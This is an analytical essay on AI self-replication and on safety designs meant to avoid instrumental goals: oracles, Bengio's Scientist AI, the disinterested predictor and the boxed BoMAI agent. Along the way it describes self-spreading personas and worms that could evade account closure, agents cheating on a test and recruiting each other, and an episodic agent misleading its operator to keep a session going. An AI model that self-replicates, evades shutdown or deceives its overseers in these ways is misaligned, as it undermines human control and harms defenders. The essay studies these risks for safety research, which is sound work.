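Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, sets out three conditions for this process, which come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The underlying mathematics, known as the Price equation, contains no reference to genes. For two types that copy themselves faithfully, it reduces to

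change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₂)/*w̄*,

where *p* is the first type's share of the population, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the factors by which the two types multiply each day, and *w̄* is the average factor. In the example, the night-time copies multiply by 1.05 and the rest by 0.95, so the night-time share rises from 1% to 1.10% on the first day. If all copies were identical, or if new copies chose their hours at random, selection would have nothing to work on.

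Exact copies of a model have the same weights, but their instructions and notes can differ. In Zhou and Freeman's installation experiment, each generation's notes helped later generations succeed more often. That was learning rather than selection, but it shows that agents can pass on useful differences without changing their weights.

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with AIs that people choose to copy. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will tend to earn more, and rivals will imitate them. Agents that have made themselves essential to a power grid or a financial system will also outlast those that people can easily switch off. How far this selection goes depends on the number of generations rather than years, and AI generations can be very short.

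He calls the resulting behaviour "selfish", meaning that it helps an AI's information spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to AIs that help people develop more intelligent AIs whose workings are harder to interpret. Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because an AI that takes over somebody's job is selfish in this sense but may still stop when its owner tells it to.

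In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that developing AI is more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild, because people with foresight decide which systems to copy. Breeders can select for obedience, and a competitive market doesn't necessarily stop them. Hendrycks's partial answer is that customers may select systems that only appear useful. But Boudry and Friederich agree with him that AIs which had "gone feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Self-replication would take the choice of what to copy away from people, so Hendrycks's argument is strongest for systems that can copy themselves without anyone's consent.

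Selection also makes one disagreement about current models less important. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests that these models may not yet have a lasting motivation to replicate. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead suggests that a lack of capability may be the main barrier. Selection doesn't require the motivation at the start, because a criminal could release the first copies, and those best at surviving would then become common.

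### Personas that spread

Copies of an agent can share one model, so copying the agent doesn't require copying the model's weights. In early 2026, large numbers of people began running agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's files and accounts. These agents differ from one another in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe each agent's personality and instructions. The weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters would take up about 50 million times as much space, even compressed to 4 bits per parameter. An agent that uploaded its text files to a rented server and started OpenClaw there would have copied everything distinctive about itself.

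Such personas can vary more easily than weights, because any edit to the files is a mutation. An agent could also work out which edits would help it spread and start a copy with those changes, whereas biological mutations happen without foresight.

Other personas depend on people to spread them. Adele Lopez described cases in 2025 in which chatbot users had grown attached to a persona and posted prompts online that would recreate it in other people's conversations. The users supply the account, the computer and the money, so the persona needs none of the technical skills that replication tests measure. If users are more likely to share personas that say they fear deletion, selection can also make those personas common, even if no system is trying to spread them.

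The forum post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* suggests that a closed model unable to steal its own weights might care more about spreading a message, and could plant that message in a worm that runs on an open model. The post cites the Hugging Face break-in as a partial precedent. The agents in that incident recruited one another through messages, but they were trying to pass a test, so it is weak evidence that models care about spreading an idea.

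While these personas depend on a few companies' models, they are easier to stop than independent copies, because the companies can close their accounts. Many websites also block automated sign-ups, and current models often stop to ask for permission. But companies process trillions of tokens a day, and a persona that behaves like an ordinary customer is hard to spot. Closing accounts will also become less effective as open models become good enough to run such agents.

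### What decades of computer worms suggest

Sceptics reply that worms are an old problem and that defenders have coped with much faster ones. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds and reached most vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Restarting a machine removed the worm, and an update released months earlier kept it out. An AI worm that doubles every three days would be about 30,000 times slower, which would give defenders far more time to react.

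The sceptics' other main argument is that large models are too big to copy easily. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, while a large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. An expert named Watkins told Live Science that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present. Moving that much data across a company's network would probably attract attention, and few of the machines receiving it could run the model.

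Slammer relied on a single weakness, but Scientific American explains that AI worms don't, so an update that closes one hole doesn't stop them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), individual attacks often failed, but the surviving copies kept returning to difficult targets until one succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 90% of the time. But real attempts on the same machine aren't independent, and repeated attempts won't succeed if the machine has no flaw the worm can exploit.

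Palisade's director warned in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that we are quickly nearing the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". This goes well beyond what Palisade's experiment showed, for the reasons Watkins gives. Those reasons are weaker for small models on ordinary devices, since these models don't need scarce processors, and few people monitor a television box's traffic or keep its software up to date. But small models are slow and make more mistakes. Both *b* and *d* in the model above are low for them, and we have only a rough idea of *b* from the tests so far and hardly any of *d*.

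Defenders could still affect both. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm might download its weights again from a public website instead of carrying them, and the website could then block it. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents to act as white blood cells. This could raise the removal rate, but if the defending agents also copied themselves, selection would act on them too, and those that put less effort into defence and more into copying would tend to spread faster.

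AI worms could do a lot of damage even if people stay in control of them. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what would happen if the ability to build such worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which policies on releasing models would help most.

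### Red lines and the European code

In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Because this prohibits the ability as well as the act, the open models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests had arguably violated it by December. A rule against only the act of unapproved copying would be easier to follow but harder to check in advance.

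The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. The call did not specify the limits, but its supporting material gave self-replication without human authorisation as one example.

European law mentions replication without forbidding it. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act includes models making copies of themselves among the risks of general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the Act's accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to assess four kinds of severe risk, including loss of control of a model. The code lists self-replication among the capabilities that can contribute to such risks. Signatories therefore have to consider replication, but the code sets no level of replication ability at which they must stop.

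### Replication in company safety frameworks

In their own frameworks, AI companies have generally listed dangerous capabilities and what they will do when a model reaches them. Replication was prominent in the early versions, but three leading companies later gave it a smaller role.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, put the ability to survive and replicate with minimal human instruction at its highest level of risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved autonomous replication to a list of "Research Categories". OpenAI said it did this because the capabilities on that list could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for the "Tracked Categories", to which the framework's thresholds apply. It said it was still working on threat models and tests for them.

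According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Replication fits the irreversibility criterion unusually well because copies that have spread are hard to recall. It is harder to measure, since success rates depend so much on what the testers supply, and its severity depends on what the copies do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a policy of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, above all for autonomous replication. The objection has force because a detailed threat model may become available only after copies have begun to spread.

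Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In October 2024, the second version replaced the replication trigger with a "checkpoint" for general autonomy. Anthropic explained that reaching the checkpoint would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation but would not automatically require stricter safeguards.

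Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026) emphasizes industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and it provides for outside review. In a risk report, the company can consider evidence about replication that a fixed test would miss, but the conclusions depend more on its own judgement.

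Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included a capability level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that level and added levels for instrumental reasoning, which are meant to detect when a model could undermine human control if nobody monitored it. The focus is now on the reasoning that could produce any instrumental goal rather than on one such goal, but this approach would miss copies that persist through selection alone, without instrumental reasoning.

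The companies' approach has a reasonable basis, because most of the harm that copies could do, such as attacking other computers, falls under categories the frameworks still track. But a threshold for hacking measures how much damage a system can do, and is a poor guide to whether anyone could remove it afterwards. The frameworks also bind only the companies that adopt them, and no company can recall an open model such as GLM-5.2 once people have downloaded it.

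## Can we get knowledge from AI without these goals?

AI can probably supply a lot of knowledge without pursuing survival, resources or copies of itself, but nobody has yet shown how to guarantee this for a very capable system. Researchers have proposed three main designs. An oracle only answers questions. A Scientist AI estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals about the state of the world. An episodic agent has a goal, but only results before the end of a session in a sealed room count toward it.

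Suppose exactly one of two drugs, A and B, shrinks a certain kind of tumour, and nobody knows which. An information-seeking agent could run the trials itself, which would give it reasons to acquire laboratories, stay switched on until the results arrived, and perhaps make copies of itself to run several trials at once. The alternative designs are meant to produce the same answer without giving the system those reasons.

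### Oracles and answers that change the world

Oracles are an old idea, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined in 2012. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an oracle still affects the world, because people act on its answers.

How much an oracle's answer can affect the outcome it predicts depends on the question. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) recommends questions whose answers stay the same whether or not anyone knows them. "Which drug shrinks the tumour?" qualifies, since a tumour doesn't respond to predictions. "Which drug relieves pain?" may not, because patients can feel better just from hearing that a drug works. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it, as when investors bid up a stock because an oracle said it would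 rise.

"Will regulators approve drug A within five years?" is a question of this kind. Suppose investors will abandon the drug if the oracle gives it less than a 50% chance, and will otherwise pay for more trials. The chance of approval is 10% if they leave and 80% if they pay. A public prediction *p* is correct only if

*P*(approval | the oracle reports *p*) = *p*,

and both 10% and 80% satisfy this. If the designers score the oracle by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, it expects −0.47 bits from reporting 10% and −0.72 from reporting 80%. It will therefore report 10% and sink the drug, simply because failure is easier to predict.

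A counterfactual oracle has no such incentive. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle with a subsystem that occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. The oracle always gives the answer that would be best if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world, because what happens there doesn't affect its reward. This design works well for warnings, because people who ask how many patients a side effect will harm want to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that they can prevent it.

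It works poorly for the approval question. Suppose the chance of approval is 40% if nobody reads the answer. Investors who read "40%" will leave, and the chance will fall to 10%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes this objection and prefers predictions that remain correct after people read them. It concedes that there are usually several such predictions and that choosing among them is itself an action.

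Neither version removes the incentive to acquire resources. Like Minsky's machine, an oracle rewarded for correct answers has a use for extra computing power, and access to hospital records would help it answer the drug question. Erasing answers doesn't change this, because better information also improves the answers nobody reads. Bengio and colleagues also warn that an oracle that maximises its accuracy over many years may try to make the world more predictable.

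### Probabilities without a goal

These problems arise because an oracle that works for rewards is still an agent. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires a system that is intelligent, can act, and has goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent but would output only probabilities and have no preferences.

It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data and weights them by Bayes' rule, starting with more weight on shorter theories. An inference machine, a neural network, then answers questions by approximately averaging over the theories.

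The system also separates what people write from what is true. Suppose the manufacturer of drug A has published a favourable study. A program that imitates text might repeat that drug A works. The Scientist AI would record only that the manufacturer published the study, and treat "drug A works" as one possible explanation. If the manufacturer would have published such a study 70% of the time if drug A worked and 30% of the time if it didn't, the probability that drug A works rises from 50% to 70%.

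The Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan over from one to the next. It also has to reject questions that contradict themselves, such as what would happen if drug A both worked and didn't. No answer to such a question is more accurate than any other, so a hidden goal could influence the answer without making it less accurate.

### Who chooses the experiment?

A 70% probability isn't enough to justify treating patients, so somebody has to run an experiment. The Scientist AI can propose one using the formula for expected information gain. It generates a possible experiment, picks one of its theories at random, weighted by probability, and simulates the result that theory predicts. Many such simulations train one network to estimate how informative an experiment would be, and another to propose informative experiments more often than uninformative ones.

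| Experiment | How often it identifies the right drug | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing both drugs on cells in a dish | 70% | 0.10 bits |
| A trial in patients | 90% | 0.46 bits |
| Giving healthy people the tumour, then treating them | 99% | 0.81 bits |

If the system proposed these invented experiments in proportion to their information gain, 59% of its proposals would be to give healthy people tumours. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the Scientist AI to screen its own proposals for danger and ethical problems. People then carry out an experiment and add the result to the data, and the cycle repeats. If they choose the trial in patients, the probability that A is the right drug rises to 95% if the result favours A, and the probability for B becomes 79% if it favours B.

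An information-seeking agent uses the same formula, but it gains something only if it survives until the trial ends. The proposing network gets its training signal from simulations and gains nothing when people run a real trial, so it loses nothing if they shut it down the next day.

However, the proposals still somewhat favor using more resources. A trial with ten times as many patients is nearly always more informative, and the formula doesn't subtract its cost. People who always accepted the most informative proposal would keep building larger laboratories on the system's advice, even though the system had no goal of acquiring them.

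### The disinterested predictor

The 2025 proposal left open whether training would produce a predictor without goals. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, took up this question in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026). The paper calls a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

Their main requirement is that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a hospital tries two versions of a predictor, and its patients do better with one of them. The developers may not keep that version for that reason, because that would select predictors by their effects, but they may add the patients' records to the data for a new training run.

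The paper also defines this requirement mathematically. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry can't pull the point towards +5 from both sides, because any pull at +3 must have an equal and opposite pull at −3. It could still pull the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The rule therefore excludes many kinds of steering, but not all.

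The central theorem limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with a filter that withholds risky answers, makes a chosen harm too much more likely than if it never answered. The harm could be that the system copies its weights to an outside server or accumulates resources. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training scores, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most *R* × *C*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, this limit is one in a million. If *C* is a million, the limit rises to one in a thousand.

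The proof is short, and its usefulness depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a filter for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors often share a cause, just as identical copies share a flaw. A predictor that had learned the wrong definition of harm could make all 10,000 errors for that reason alone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that *R* could be much larger if the dangerous errors happen to be ones that training barely penalises. Tests could show that a claimed value of *R* is too low, but passing them wouldn't prove it right.

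The argument for safety has other assumptions:

- The data and the initial weights on theories are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to steer the predictions.
- The filter would be adequate if the predictor were perfectly honest, including when many harmless-looking answers add up.
- Training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors, which is the assumption that *C* is small.

The theorem's standard of danger also depends on what the data support. If nothing in the data suggests that drug A damages the heart, an honest predictor may recommend it and patients may die, but the paper treats this as an honest mistake outside its scope. It also excludes deliberate misuse, interactions among several predictors, and agents that people build around a predictor. It doesn't provide a finished method for separating claims from facts in the training data. Developers would have to train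 the full design from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. In the meantime, the 2025 paper suggests adapting existing language models to check other systems' actions, with weaker guarantees.

### An agent whose rewards end with the session

Another approach is to keep the goal but limit the period it covers. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an idealised agent called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the session, and any remaining steps bring zero reward. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise the current session's reward, which is fixed by the time it can affect anything outside the room.

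For the drug task, the operator brings in the published records, asks which drug works, and scores the answer before leaving. The agent has no use for a laboratory outside the room and loses nothing if the operator switches it off after the session, but during the session it has a reason to keep the operator in the room.

A human mentor does the exploring. Before each session, the agent calculates how much information it expects to gain by letting the mentor choose its actions. The chance that the mentor takes over is this gain times a constant, up to 100%. If the constant is 0.5 per bit and the expected gain is 0.4 bits, the chance is 20%. The chance falls towards zero over time because the agent has only a finite amount to learn. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier version, Cohen explains that an agent that explored for itself might have to try killing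 everyone to check whether this brought a high reward. The earlier theorem on exploration and destruction is based on the same danger.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Their safety result is more delicate, because the agent has to learn that the outside world can't affect its reward. It might instead model its reward as whatever number the computer's memory ends up containing, and try to trick the operator into getting someone to change that number later. To discourage this, the design penalises models of the world that need a lot of memory during a session. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

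According to the theorem, as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 100% that the agent will eventually plan only with models in which its actions can't affect its current reward through the outside world. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that sufficiently accurate models of the dangerous kind need more memory than the true model does.

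The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared the smallest successful neural networks for ten simple test environments. An environment with two variables needed a network 20 units wide, while two environments with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600. This suggests that larger worlds take more memory to model, but the important comparison, between modeling the same room with and without the outside world, wasn't tested. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, and building the agent would take far too much computation.

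#### Convincing answers and correct ones

The operator can reward only an answer that seems right. In the online discussion, Wei Dai gave the example of a patient who asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent has a reason to say no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano added that people who relied on answers that only looked good would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that operators could safely keep adjusting a system that has no goals in the outside world until its answers improved. If they found an error, for example, they could ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal.

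This problem is hard to avoid in the drug task. Only a trial outside the room can show which drug works, and it may take years. If the operator waits for the result before rewarding the agent, the reward depends on the outside world and the room no longer isolates the agent. If the operator gives the reward sooner, it depends on how persuasive the agent is.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a variant that could help. After hearing the agent's explanation, the operator writes down a probability that drug A will win the trial. The agent tries to maximise the expected logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the true result. This expected score is highest when the operator's probability matches the agent's, so the agent has an incentive to inform the operator honestly. It predicts the trial's result with a model in which its actions don't affect the records, so it has no incentive to rig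 them. Outside a sealed room, though, it would have an incentive to seize power and replace the operator with someone better at predicting.

### Where the instrumental goals could return

| Design | Self-preservation | Resources | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with rewards for correct answers | Staying on lets it answer more questions | Computing power and hospital records make it surer about the drugs | Copies can analyse more records |
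| Scientist AI | Returns if a user keeps asking for the next step towards a goal | Returns if people always accept the most informative trial | Returns if a user carries out a plan that includes more copies |
| Episodic agent | It has a reason to keep the session going | It can use only what is in the room | Copies outside the room can't raise its reward |

#### Could training create a goal anyway?

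A predictor might acquire a goal that nobody gave it. Bengio and colleagues reply that theories with hidden agendas take more bits to describe, and that ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less plausible before any evidence is considered. Planning a takeover would also use up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

This is a good argument about the theories, but people would run a neural network that only approximates them, and the network could have a goal that isn't in any of the theories. The 2026 paper replies that such a goal would have to cause coordinated errors to do harm, so its reply again depends on the unproven claim that *C* and *R* are small. The paper also concedes that the system might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

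Ending rewards for outcomes would still remove one known cause of trouble. OpenAI found that training had rewarded the kind of cheating that its agents later carried over to Hugging Face. But developers reward outcomes because doing so improves their products, so they would face constant pressure to break the rule that keeps a predictor disinterested.

#### What if users turn a predictor into an agent?

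With very little work, a user could give the Scientist AI the goal and memory that its designers left out. The user could write a program that repeatedly asks the AI which action would most help to identify the right drug by Friday, carries out the answer, and feeds back the result. The answers may include renting more computers or preventing a shutdown.

Bengio and colleagues propose that a second instance of the Scientist AI estimate the risk of each action and block any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. A threshold for single actions isn't enough, because small risks add up over many actions. A user with their own copy of the system could also delete the filter. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures can't solve this alone, and they call for security around the system and laws on its use. A disinterested predictor would therefore be much safer if it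 ran only on its developer's computers than if anyone could download it.

#### Is leaving experiments to people too slow?

Critics expect systems that run their own experiments to outcompete those that have to wait for people. The wait matters more when experiments are short. If the drug trial takes two years and people need a month to review the proposal, the answer arrives about 4% later. If a test in an automated laboratory takes an hour and a person takes a day to approve it, each result takes 25 hours instead of one.

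Bengio and colleagues answer that people don't have to approve every step. An ordinary program whose rules people can inspect could search databases, run simulations and call the predictor, as long as nobody trains the predictor on the results. This would recover much of the speed, but it would also create a kind of agent their theorem doesn't cover.

People could instead approve tests in batches. Reviewing 100 one-hour tests together would cut the average time per result to about an hour and a quarter, but the system would have to choose all 100 before seeing any results.
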